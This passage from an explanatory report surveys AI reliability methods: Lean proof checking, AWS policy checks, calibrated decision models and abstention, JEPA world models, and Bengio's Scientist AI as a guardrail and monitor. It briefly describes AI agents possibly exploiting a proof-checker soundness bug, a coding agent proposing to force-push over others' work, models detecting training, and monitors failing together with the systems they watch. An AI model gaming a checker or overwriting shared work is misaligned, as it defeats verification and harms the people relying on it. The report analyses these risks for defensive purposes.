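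They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. This rules out a perfect translator but does not limit how accurate a translator can be on ordinary texts. Google DeepMind's collection of AI-formalised papers, *Formal Papers*, carries a warning that Lean has checked the proofs but people still need to verify that the statements are faithful.

### Program specifications and bugs in the checker

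For software, the statement to prove is a specification, a formal description of what the program must do. If a specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean will accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Someone has to think of that requirement, and of any limits on time or memory that matter.

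Language models make the remaining work cheaper. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Leo Yao (2026) notes that verified code has been too expensive for most production software, and that recent benchmarks measure how well models turn a specification into code with a proof. A high score on these benchmarks does not show that a company's own specification is complete.

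The checker itself can also be wrong, though this is less likely. In August 2026, de Moura published a report on a soundness bug in Lean. One commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* had heard from better-informed people that such bugs appear only in deliberately constructed examples. Another thought that a swarm of unsupervised AI agents might find one and exploit it. That concern is reasonable for models whose training rewards any proof that Lean accepts. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker would reduce the risk, since both programs would have to accept the same invalid step.

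### Checking answers against company rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies a similar idea to ordinary documents. Its Automated Reasoning checks test whether a chatbot's answer follows from an organisation's rules. A language model first turns a document, such as a staff handbook, into what AWS calls a policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a policy consists of variables, formal logic rules and, optionally, custom types. In an example from the consulting firm CloudThat, the software produced 71 rules and 80 variables from a workplace policy document. One rule sets `arePaycheckAdvancesPermitted` to false, and another describes a 15-minute break every four hours.

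The system translates a user's question and the chatbot's answer into premises and claims. If the chatbot promises a 30-minute break to an employee who has worked for four hours, the four hours of work are the premise and the 30-minute break is the claim. A logic program finds that this contradicts the break rule and returns "invalid". For a 15-minute break it returns "valid", which AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding* defines as logically implied by the premises, with no possible alternative interpretation. The result also lists the rules that support it, so a person can look them up.

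According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*, the system returns "impossible" if the premises make no logical sense or the rules conflict. This case needs its own label because any claim follows from contradictory rules. Without the label, two conflicting paragraphs in a handbook could lead the system to mark every answer valid.

The system assigns each statement's translation into logic a confidence between 0 and 1 (AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation*). If the confidence is below a threshold, the system returns `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS` instead of valid or invalid (AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*). For example, "a break every four hours" could mean one break or two in an eight-hour shift. The system can then return the competing readings, with up to two scenarios that show how they differ (AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding*).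 If the system misreads a statement with high confidence, the wrong translation still reaches the logic program.

Amazon advertises verification accuracy of up to 99% for the service. Its researchers have also reported soundness above 99%, meaning that the check almost never marks an answer valid when the policy does not support it. A check with high soundness can still leave many correct answers unconfirmed. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, a check that validates 300 correct answers and one wrong one lets through only 1% of the wrong answers but leaves 600 correct ones unconfirmed.

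Soundness also assumes that the extracted policy is correct. If the software had recorded the 15-minute break as 50 minutes, the system would validate every promise of a 50-minute break. Customers have to find such mistakes by testing. AWS's *Address failed Automated Reasoning policy tests* tells them to review the extracted rules after a failed test and repair the policy with corrections called annotations.

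### Tasks without a usable specification

Mathematics, cryptographic code, chip logic and access rules suit this approach because people can say exactly what counts as correct. Formalizing it can still be laborious. Computational Complexity's post *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a simple combination of bitwise operations that obviously takes little time to compute, but proving this in Lean for a formal model of a computer is very complicated. Better models are making this work easier. After the post was drafted, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result in the same difficult area.

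Nobody can formally state the requirements for many other tasks, such as summarising a meeting fairly, giving a patient good advice or writing a persuasive legal argument. A developer can formalise parts of these requirements, such as a maximum dose or a rule that every cited case must exist in a database, but a checker can enforce only those parts.

Facts about the world cannot be proved from the axioms of mathematics alone. The sentence "Adam Kalai was born on March 3" is easy to formalise, and a checker can compare it with a register of births, but it will repeat any error in the register. Control software is an intermediate case, because a proof can show that a program closes a valve whenever the measured pressure exceeds a limit, but it has to assume that the sensor and valve work. Safety standards for hardware failures still apply to the sensor and valve.

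### Whether this is a new architecture

Adding a proof checker to a language model changes the system design but not the network's architecture. Aleph scored 668 out of 672 with the same GPT-5.2 that other customers use as a chatbot, and a state-space, diffusion or energy-based model could replace it. The results therefore give no reason to abandon autoregressive generation. They also count against LeCun's argument about long answers, at least where a checker exists.

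Someone who needs a reliable proof is choosing a whole system, and adding a proof checker such as Lean changes that system's errors more than replacing attention or changing the order in which the model writes text has so far. The choice of network affects how many problems the system solves, how long it takes and what it costs. It also affects accuracy when the network writes the formal statement, because Lean checks the proof against whatever statement it receives, even if that statement misrepresents the original problem.

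## Models with restricted outputs: typed answers, permitted actions and abstention

A proof checker rejects wrong answers after a model has written them. Some developers instead limit the model's output to a list of answers or actions. The best-known example is Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Jev reads text and returns values such as "billing" or "yes" with a probability for each, but it cannot write a sentence. Willison prefers the name "decision model" for such systems in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026). Several companies now sell them, including Microsoft, according to *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026).

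### From a support ticket to a typed answer

A request to Jev contains a "state" (the text or data to judge) and one or more questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types of question. A Choice picks an option from a list, a Score places the state on an ordered scale, and a Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) recorded Jev's answers about a support ticket from a customer who had to pay two contractors by Friday but whose payouts kept failing.

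| Question | Type | Jev's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four teams should handle this? | Choice | Billing, 0.97 |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | Noul | Yes, 0.89 |
| How frustrated is the customer? | Score, four levels | "Frustrated", 0.66 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | Noul | Yes, 0.07 |

Jev answers each question without seeing its other answers, so the developer's code must combine them and resolve any contradictions. Choice and Score answers come with a confidence value, which AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes as a summary of how concentrated the probabilities are.

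TypeSafe has disclosed little about how its models produce answers. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by the company's founder (Almeida, 2026), mentions a new architecture and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) notes that TypeSafe has not published the reward, the training data or the architecture.

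### Three claims in "can't hallucinate"

Almeida writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". The design guarantees only that the output always has the declared form, but a buyer could also take the claim to mean that the value is correct or that the probability is accurate.

Suppose a shop refunds purchases up to 30 days old, and a customer asks on April 5 for a refund on something bought on March 2, 34 days earlier. The model can answer "approve", "deny" or "refer to a person", and it returns "approve" with a probability of 0.94. The answer is wrong, but the software can act on it immediately because its form is valid. This one case doesn't show whether the 0.94 was accurate. If 94 of every 100 answers given that probability are right, the figure is accurate and this is one of the six expected errors. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident.

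Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic, according to its documentation. The 30-day rule therefore belongs in ordinary code. In TypeSafe's refund example, Jev estimates whether the customer wants a refund, and code checks eligibility and applies the limit.

The restriction prevents one serious kind of hallucination. A model that can only choose from a database of court rulings may cite the wrong ruling, but it cannot invent one. *Jev* (Cornelißen, 2026) similarly states that the design rules out type errors but not hallucinations. The restriction also introduces a new kind of error. If the right answer is missing from the list, the model has to pick a wrong one, which is why Jevals recommends including an "other" option.

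### Constrained decoding

Conventional language models can also produce answers in a fixed form. In constrained decoding, software checks before each token which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. This can prevent malformed tool calls, a common failure of the small diffusion models.

Constrained decoding can change the answer as well as its form. Suppose that in the refund case a model assigns a probability of 50% to "approve", 20% to "deny" and 30% to "Unfortunately". If the software permits only the first two, "approve" rises to 71% and "deny" to 29%. But a reply that began with "Unfortunately" would almost certainly have refused the refund. Approval and refusal were therefore about equally likely before the restriction, which made approval, the wrong answer, much more likely than refusal.

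Ibrahim and Zaki compared Jev with 19 conventional language models on 18 text-labelling tasks, such as identifying misinformation or the emotion in a message. Jev and two small decision models gave no invalid answers in 23,703 calls. When the researchers made conventional models use a structured output format, accuracy changed by less than a point, and a few answers were still invalid.

They also ran a nearly matched comparison. They restricted a conventional model with 600 million parameters to the same set of answer letters, then tested it with and without an independent version of TypeSafe's training for calibrated decisions. The training raised the model's median macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare and common labels equal weight, from 27.8 to 36.1. The restriction was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the training.

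A developer doesn't need a new type of network to get typed answers with probabilities, because software can read the probability a conventional model gives each option. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that these probabilities were better calibrated than Jev's. The title of *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) states that language models "are already Jev-style decision models".

### Permitted actions

The same restriction can apply to what an agent does. Scaled Cognition has a model for agents that can take only permitted actions. Jevals recorded how Jev handles such a choice. A coding agent assigned to fix a login test proposed to force its version of the code onto a project's main branch, which can overwrite other people's work. Jev could only run the command, ask the user or block the command. It gave asking a probability of 0.50 and blocking 0.49. Running the command was a permitted option, so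 avoiding it depended on the probabilities Jev assigned, not on the restriction.

Developers can get a stronger guarantee by changing the list of permitted actions to suit the situation. If code offers "approve refund" only after checking that the date qualifies, the model cannot approve the 34-day refund. But somebody has to write complete rules, as with the company policies that AWS turns into logic. An agent limited to $100 per refund could still refund the same order twice unless another rule forbids it.

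### How often decision models are right

Jev scores well on JevBench partly because it is cheap. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) tested 21 systems on 534 decisions in September 2026 and rated them on intelligence, calibration, speed and cost. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four ratings, and cheaper systems get higher cost ratings.

| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Overall |
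|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | 75.4 |
| SemIf (built on Qwen3.5-4B) | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | 57.8 |

Jev ranked first overall, but the two conventional language models at the bottom of the table did better on both error-related ratings. If speed and cost were excluded, Jev would score 86, Luna 93 and DeepSeek 96.

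In October, Inception said that its decision model, Mercury Decide, outperforms Jev on benchmarks including JevBench and LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. The text of the announcement gives no scores. A higher JevBench score could come from a lower price, so the claim does not show that Mercury Decide makes fewer errors. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *LegalBench* page on October 1 with 88.56%, so the leading conventional model got more than one answer in ten wrong.

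Independent tests of Jev give mixed results. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, it scored below the best language model on 14 of the 15 main tasks, by a median of 11.6 points, but cost about a forty-fourth as much. They picked the best language model separately for each task using the same test items, which makes the gap look somewhat larger. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated seven political science studies and found Jev about as good as a mid-priced commercial language model.

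Jev did better on police reports of Texas car crashes. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compared its answers with 2,416 human judgements of what the reports contained. Jev's F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that were right with the share of true cases it found, was 0.908. One leading language model scored 0.059 higher, and another did about as well as Jev. The results were less favourable in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026), which tested six decision models on finding failures in 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. The target was to catch at least 80% of the failures with at least 80% of the alarms correct. Three models could meet it, but Jev could not.

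### Whether the confidence is accurate

At the same reported confidence, Jev is right more often on some tasks than on others. The table shows how often its answers were right in Ibrahim and Zaki's study when it reported a confidence of at least 0.9.

| Task | Right at 0.9 confidence or above |
|---|---|
| Figurative language | 97.5% |
| Features of Indian English | 92.2% |
| Changes in word meaning | 90.9% |
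| Power relations in Wikipedia discussions | 64.4% |
| Predicting toxic conversations | 61.1% |
| Empathy in peer support | 38.3% |

On the empathy task, Jev gave 78% of items a confidence of at least 0.9, although its accuracy on them was barely above the task's base rate. Even trained people disagree about some of these labels, but a user who trusted Jev's confidence would still have accepted hundreds of answers that contradict the human labels. Jev's median calibration error across tasks was 0.157, lower than that of the confidence 16 of the 19 language models stated in words, but Claude Opus 5's median error was only 0.066.

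The direction of the error varies too. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) found that Jev was overconfident, with an average confidence of 88.1% and an accuracy of 79.5%. On the crash reports, Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough. In a test Islam describes, Jev predicted 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose face 1 every time, assigning it an average probability of 82.9%, and was right on 19.0% of the rolls.

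Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no model can be calibrated for every user. Suppose two companies each have 100 emails to which Jev gives a 70% probability of being spam. At one company 70 of them are spam, and at the other only 40. Jev receives the same kind of text in both cases and gives the same answer, so it is calibrated for the first company and overconfident for the second.

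### Abstention

A system that can abstain uses its confidence to decide which cases to answer. Suppose it receives 1,000 cases, answers the 900 in which its confidence is above a threshold, and passes the other 100 to a person. If 9 of its answers are wrong, it has answered 90% of the cases, with an error rate of 1% on those it answered. Raising the threshold would usually lower the error rate but send more cases to the person.

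How much abstention helps depends on which cases the system withholds. If it would have made 40 errors on the 100 withheld cases, abstention cuts its errors from 49 to 9. If it would have made only one, abstention leaves its error rate unchanged and gives the person more work. The person's mistakes also count. If the person gets 5 of the 100 cases wrong, the whole process makes 14 errors in 1,000 cases, or 1.4%.

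This arrangement would suit a refund desk that can tolerate 2% errors in its automatic decisions and has staff to handle a tenth of its requests. Nine errors in 900 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.9%, so showing that the system meets even a 1% limit would take more evidence. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is a hundredth of the observed rate. Abstention also requires someone who can take over in time, or a safe default such as stopping a machine. A system that has to act within milliseconds cannot refer the case to a person.

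Raising the threshold may not be enough to meet a strict limit on errors. On Islam's banking messages, where Jev chose among 77 customer intents, a user who wanted 95% of automatic answers to be right could automate about 58% to 60% of the messages. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 2.5% of those were wrong. No threshold can be higher than 1.0, so a user who needed an error rate of 1% could not have reached it by raising the threshold. For 6.2% of all messages, Jev gave the correct intent a probability of exactly 0, so using its second choice would not have corrected those errors.

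For rare events, the error rate among answered cases can mislead. If one crash report in 100 mentions a lost wheel, a system that always answers "no" never abstains and is wrong only 1% of the time, but it finds none of those reports. Rafe and Das therefore look only at the reports Jev flags, and calculate how many of them a person must read to reach a given share of correct flags. They check each threshold on reports they did not use to choose it, because a threshold usually looks better on the cases used to set it.

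### When the inputs change

An abstention threshold can stop working without any visible sign. Suppose the 900 answered cases consist of 880 routine requests with 4 errors and 20 requests about a new product with 5 errors. If the product becomes popular and accounts for 200 of the next 900 answered cases, and the error rate for each type of request stays the same, the system makes about 53 errors instead of 9, or 5.9% instead of 1%. It still answers 900 cases and abstains on 100, and its confidence values may look the same.

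Users can recalibrate a model with examples they have labelled themselves. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, tested how well Jev judges whether a passage answers a search query. Of the passages to which it gave a probability above 0.9, only 66% were relevant. They then adjusted each probability p with the formula

p′ = σ(a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b),

where σ converts the result back into a probability, and a and b are two numbers fitted to 2,257 human judgements from a 2019 test. The adjustment removed much of the error on a 2021 test with a different collection of passages, so calibration can survive some changes in the inputs. In Islam's test, 50 labelled messages were enough for a similar correction to reduce the calibration error by about a third.

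This formula doesn't change how the model ranks its cases. If the system answers the same number of cases as before, it makes the same errors, though the user has a better idea of where to set the threshold. Recalibration therefore cannot help on a task like empathy, where the model's confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

Users have to keep checking some of the system's high-confidence answers to notice a change in the inputs. In a random sample of 50 such answers, a reviewer should find about three errors at the new rate of 5.9%, and usually none or one at the old rate of 1%. If the error limit were 1 in 10,000, the reviewer would have to check tens of thousands of answers, and the inputs could change again before the check was finished.

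## Systems built on a world model: JEPA and the Scientist AI proposal

Some researchers build systems around a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Software can use it to compare the predicted results of several actions before taking one. LeCun favours the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which researchers have tried on real robots. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true. So far it exists mainly as a theory.

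### Predicting an encoding instead of a picture

A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA predicts only an encoding, the list of numbers that a network called the encoder computes from a picture. With x for the current picture, a for an action, E for the encoder and P for the predictor, the predicted encoding is

ẑ = P(E(x), a).

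Training brings ẑ closer to the encoding of the picture that came next. An encoder could make this trivial by giving every picture the same encoding, so developers have to prevent that.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with about 1 billion parameters on over a million hours of internet video. It learned by predicting the encodings of hidden parts of each clip. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplied the target encodings, which kept the encodings from all becoming the same. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of the arm's movements. Both networks are transformers, and the predictor is autoregressive.

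A controlled experiment in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) supports predicting encodings rather than the observations themselves. It compared two models with the same network, one for each target. The model that predicted encodings kept a higher success rate as plans grew longer and observations noisier, and the difference was clearest on tasks that needed 25 planning steps.

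### A three-step plan

Suppose a robot's gripper is 5 cm above a table and has to move 30 cm to the right, ending at the same height. A glass stands between 10 and 20 cm along the way, so the operator requires the gripper to be at least 10 cm high there. No single move may be longer than 13 cm. For simplicity, the encoding is just two numbers, the distance along the table and the height. A plan's score, called its energy, is the sum of the differences in distance and height between its predicted end and the goal (30, 5).

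| Plan | Predicted positions after each move | Energy | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | (10, 5), (20, 5), (30, 5) | 0 | No, it hits the glass |
| Over the glass | (10, 12), (20, 12), (30, 5) | 0 | Yes |
| Over the glass, shorter moves | (8, 12), (16, 12), (24, 9) | 10 | Yes |

The software picks the second plan but carries out only its first move. It then takes a new picture and plans again. If the gripper has ended up at (9, 11) instead of (10, 12), the next plan starts from (9, 11).

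V-JEPA 2 uses the same loop but represents each picture with about 360,000 numbers. The user gives the goal as a picture, which the encoder converts into numbers. The software samples hundreds of possible actions, keeps those with the lowest energy, samples again near them, and repeats this several times.

### LeCun's case for goals and limits

*追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports that LeCun does not see how a system could act sensibly without predicting the results of its actions. It also describes a 2024 study of a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The model gave reasonable routes but did badly when it had to take a detour, as if it had learned descriptions of trips but not a map of the streets.

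LeCun argues that a JEPA system would be more reliable than a language model because its goal and limits are part of the search that selects each action. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, but it may still fail to follow one. A JEPA system's planner discards every plan that it predicts will break a limit, and an operator can change a limit without retraining the system.

This works well for limits on the action itself, such as the 13 cm cap, because software can measure a proposed move exactly. But software can check a language model's proposed actions in the same way, so such a cap is no reason to prefer a world model. Limits on consequences, such as not hitting the glass, need a prediction and are only as reliable as that prediction. If the arm sags 3 cm lower than the model predicts, the gripper crosses at 9 cm instead of 12 and knocks the glass over, although the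 plan satisfied every limit.

### V-JEPA 2's robot trials

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in its training data. It attempted each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, and, in one lab, with Cosmos, a world model that generates video.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | Cosmos, one lab |
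|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | not tested |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | not tested |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 did at least as well as Octo on every task, but the two were trained on different data with different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. V-JEPA 2's failure rates on tasks with objects ranged from 20% to 75%. It succeeded in all 20 reaching attempts, but 20 attempts are only enough to support a failure rate below about 14%.

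The robot also needed more human help than the word "planning" suggests. For pick-and-place, people supplied three goal pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. In the comparison with Cosmos, it planned only one action ahead. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. They capped each move at about 13 cm because the training data contained few larger ones. The trials show that the system can pursue a goal set at run time, but they do not test whether it can keep to limits on the consequences of its actions.

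### Prediction errors over a long plan

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how small errors compound when a model feeds its predictions back into itself. A single error can also be large. In one test, the V-JEPA 2 arm needed to move 10 cm, but the move with the lowest energy was only about 5 cm. Planning again after each move corrects much of this error. If the arm always covered half the remaining distance, it would be 0.6 cm from the goal after four moves, but without replanning it would stop 5 cm short.

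Better prediction does not always lead to better plans. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that in TwoRoom, a simulated environment, planning with a JEPA called LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. If the risk of failure per step were constant, it would have reached 78% of the goals at 100 steps, so the average risk per step is higher for more distant goals.

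*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction, found evidence against the obvious explanation, which is that errors compound. It compared three saved versions of the model whose single-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better over short distances. Over long distances, the least accurate version planned best, and the other two did worse than random actions, with the most accurate version doing worst.

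*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* attributes planning failures to the planner's objective, its measure of how close a plan comes to the goal. For example, when the goal is just behind a wall, a plan that ends against the wall may score better than one that goes halfway to the door. A more accurate predictor would not change that ranking. The size of the search is another obstacle. With 100 options per step, there are a million three-step plans and 10⁵⁰ plans of 25 steps, so the software can try only a tiny fraction of the long ones.

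Breaking the task into stages helps with both problems. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) cites HWM, a system that plans at several time scales and raised success on a real pick-and-place task from 0% to 70%.

### Details that the encoding loses

An encoding is useful because it leaves out detail, but the planner cannot account for anything the encoding omits. *FF-JEPA* (2026) counted the resulting failures in a system that predicts intermediate goals. In PushT, where a small pusher must move a T-shaped block into place, the pusher left the picture in 150 of 512 episodes (29%). The encoding then no longer contained the pusher, but the predicted goals kept showing it next to the block, and the system did not recover. These 150 episodes included 49 of the 50 worst results.

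A wider camera view might prevent that failure. A second type of failure in the same study has more to do with the encoding itself. On tasks with a simulated robot arm, failures clustered at the moment of contact, when success depends on an object's exact position. The researchers converted the predicted encodings back into pictures, and in the failures they illustrate, the arm was sharp but the object was faint or blurred.

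### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner that tries many plans tends to pick one that the model has wrongly scored as good. Suppose it compares 800 plans that would all end 10 cm from the goal, and the model's estimates of that distance have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The plan that looks best will, on average, appear to end only about 3.6 cm away. Searching longer makes this worse because it gives the planner more chances to find a plan whose distance the model badly underestimates.

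*JEPA-Anything* (2026) notes that even a small prediction error can lead a planner to rank a poor sequence of actions above a better one. Its remedy is a model that divides the prediction into four parts. This model improved planning over an ordinary JEPA of the same size for two simulated bodies, but not for a third.

New observations do not correct a mistake that the model makes every time. In another of FF-JEPA's tasks, about 88% of failures ended with the robot stuck against an obstacle. The world model predicted progress where the path was blocked, so the system set the same intermediate goal each time it replanned. The robot's camera and motors were working normally, and an operator looking only at the predictions would have seen nothing wrong.

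### JEPA training for language models

LLM-JEPA applies part of this idea to text. It trains a language model on pairs that express the same thing in two ways, such as a description and the matching code, and rewards the model when the encoding of one predicts the encoding of the other. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports significant improvements over ordinary fine-tuning on three tests: writing search patterns from descriptions (NL-RX), school mathematics (GSM8K) and database queries (Spider). The gains appeared in both the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families.

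The method needs such pairs, which most text lacks. *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) mentions a later method designed to work without them. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) found in *ER-JEPA* that matching encodings do not necessarily make a model's predictions accurate or stable. When they had the model revisit stored training pairs, it did better than LLM-JEPA on the same three tests and on a set of factual questions.

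LLM-JEPA still writes its answer one token at a time and does not search over actions or apply limits. Its gains suggest the extra training signal is useful but are not evidence for LeCun's argument about planning.

### AMI Labs

LeCun chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Serena, one of its investors, says the company aims to build systems that plan under real-world constraints, with an emphasis on safety and reliability. The health-technology company Nabla is due to get first access to AMI's models and hopes to use them to build medical systems that US regulators can certify (Fortune, 2025).

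These are still plans. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, who co-wrote the V-JEPA 2 paper, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products (ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026)). French Tech Journal's page about AMI lists LeWorldModel, but it is unclear how much of that work the company did. Meta developed V-JEPA 2 before LeCun left.

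### Scientist AI: probabilities for statements

Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would take a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and return the probability that it is true. Bengio set out the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and his non-profit, LawZero, is developing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account.

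The Scientist AI proposal calls for a non-agentic core, the Predictor, which would have no goals of its own and no preference about the effects of its answers. Two changes to training are supposed to achieve this.

The first change is that, before training, software would label each record in the data as either a fact or a communication act. Facts include direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of programs. Almost everything else would be labeled a communication act, such as "The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward". It is certain that someone made the claim, but the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

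The second change is a rule that training must never reward the Predictor for how its answers affect the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of self-fulfilling predictions with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. A Predictor trained only to explain a fixed set of past data would gain nothing from making its predictions come true.

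### How disagreement becomes uncertainty

The Predictor is meant to match a Bayesian posterior. It should weight each explanation of the data by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits, then average the explanations' predictions. Suppose a plant operator asks whether opening a valve will burst a tank, and three explanations fit the sensor readings.

| Explanation | Weight | Chance of a burst if the valve opens |
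|---|---|---|
| The pipe is clear | 60% | 1% |
| The pipe is partly blocked | 30% | 20% |
| The pipe is fully blocked and a sensor is faulty | 10% | 90% |

The average is 15.6%. A system that used only the most likely explanation would give 1%. Suppose an inspection then finds no blockage. The chance of that result is 95% if the pipe is clear, 20% if it is partly blocked and 5% if it is fully blocked, so the weights change to about 90%, 9% and 1%, and the risk falls to 3.5%.

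A separate program, the guardrail, would use these numbers to allow or block an action or answer. It would compare the odds of harm if the system goes ahead with the odds if it abstains. If the tank has a 1% chance of bursting with the valve shut, opening the valve multiplies the odds by 18 before the inspection and by 3.6 afterwards. If the limit were a fivefold increase, the guardrail would block opening the valve before the inspection and allow it afterwards.

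Bengio and colleagues expect the system to err towards caution because any dangerous explanation that remains plausible raises its estimate of the risk. The same reasoning applies to facts missing from the training data. If asked for a birthday it had never seen, an ideal Predictor would have no more information than a conventional model, but it would show its uncertainty by giving each date a probability of about 0.3% instead of stating one as fact.

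However, the average includes only the explanations that the system considers. If it never considers a blocked pipe, it reports a 1% risk, and the operator sees no disagreement that would signal a problem. Bengio and colleagues assume that a correct explanation always starts with some weight, which is reasonable for an ideal system that considers every possible program. A real system would estimate the average from a small sample of explanations.

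### What the safety theorem covers

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, at any level of training error, among those that random initialisation could produce. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

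Those two numbers are invented. The theorem does not prove that either R or C is small. The researchers argue that R is small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated false answers about risk, and that C is small because training never rewards harm.

For reliability, the theorem's scope matters more than the size of the bound. The theorem does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and these include most of the errors that users of current language models complain about. It also measures danger by what the data could reveal, so a hazard absent from the data can pass the guardrail. According to a separate argument about ordinary errors, cases in which the Predictor is confident and the ideal posterior is not should become vanishingly rare with enough computation. How much computation that would take is unknown.

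### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues answer several objections, including that almost all text outside mathematics and science would count as communication acts, so the Predictor would have little practice at judging facts. They reply that training would make it estimate whether each claim is true as part of explaining why someone made it. They also assume that true facts usually give the simplest explanation, since one fact can account for what many sources say. They say experiments must test this assumption. It seems weakest where many people repeat the same mistake for the same reason.

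Another objection is that the Predictor's answers might not match what the network has computed internally. The design requires the Predictor to reason through explicit statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another, which would expose some mismatches. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because some internal information may not be expressible in words.

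Critics also point out that companies want agents, not systems that only answer questions. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio replied that a non-agentic Predictor could soon serve as a monitor for other companies' agents. *AI Safety* (2026) supports that role but adds that the Predictor would need independent verification and operational controls. Bengio and colleagues also accept that developers could build an agent around the Predictor, and their theorem does not cover such an agent's safety.

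### What LawZero has tested

LawZero has funding to test the idea, including CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*).

The published evidence for Scientist AI is still thin. The step that sorts text into facts and communication acts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. The experiment on LawZero's research page tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it read one sentence, then asked it to identify that sentence. The models could often do this perfectly. The experiment may help researchers study whether models can detect that they are in training, but it does not measure how accurate or cautious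 a Scientist AI would be.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to train an existing language model further on labelled data with their objective, then compare its accuracy and safety with the original's. Because both versions would share the same initial training, the comparison could show whether the new training lowers a model's confidence in the answers it gets wrong.

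## Whether systems of different design fail on the same inputs

Bengio hopes that a Predictor could monitor other companies' agents. Like any second system added for safety, a monitor helps only if it is right on inputs where the first system is wrong. If two systems each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 input in 10,000. If the second system fails on 60% of the inputs that defeat the first, both fail on 60 in 10,000. The second system can then prevent at most 40% of the first one's failures, instead of 99%.

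### Voting, comparing and taking over

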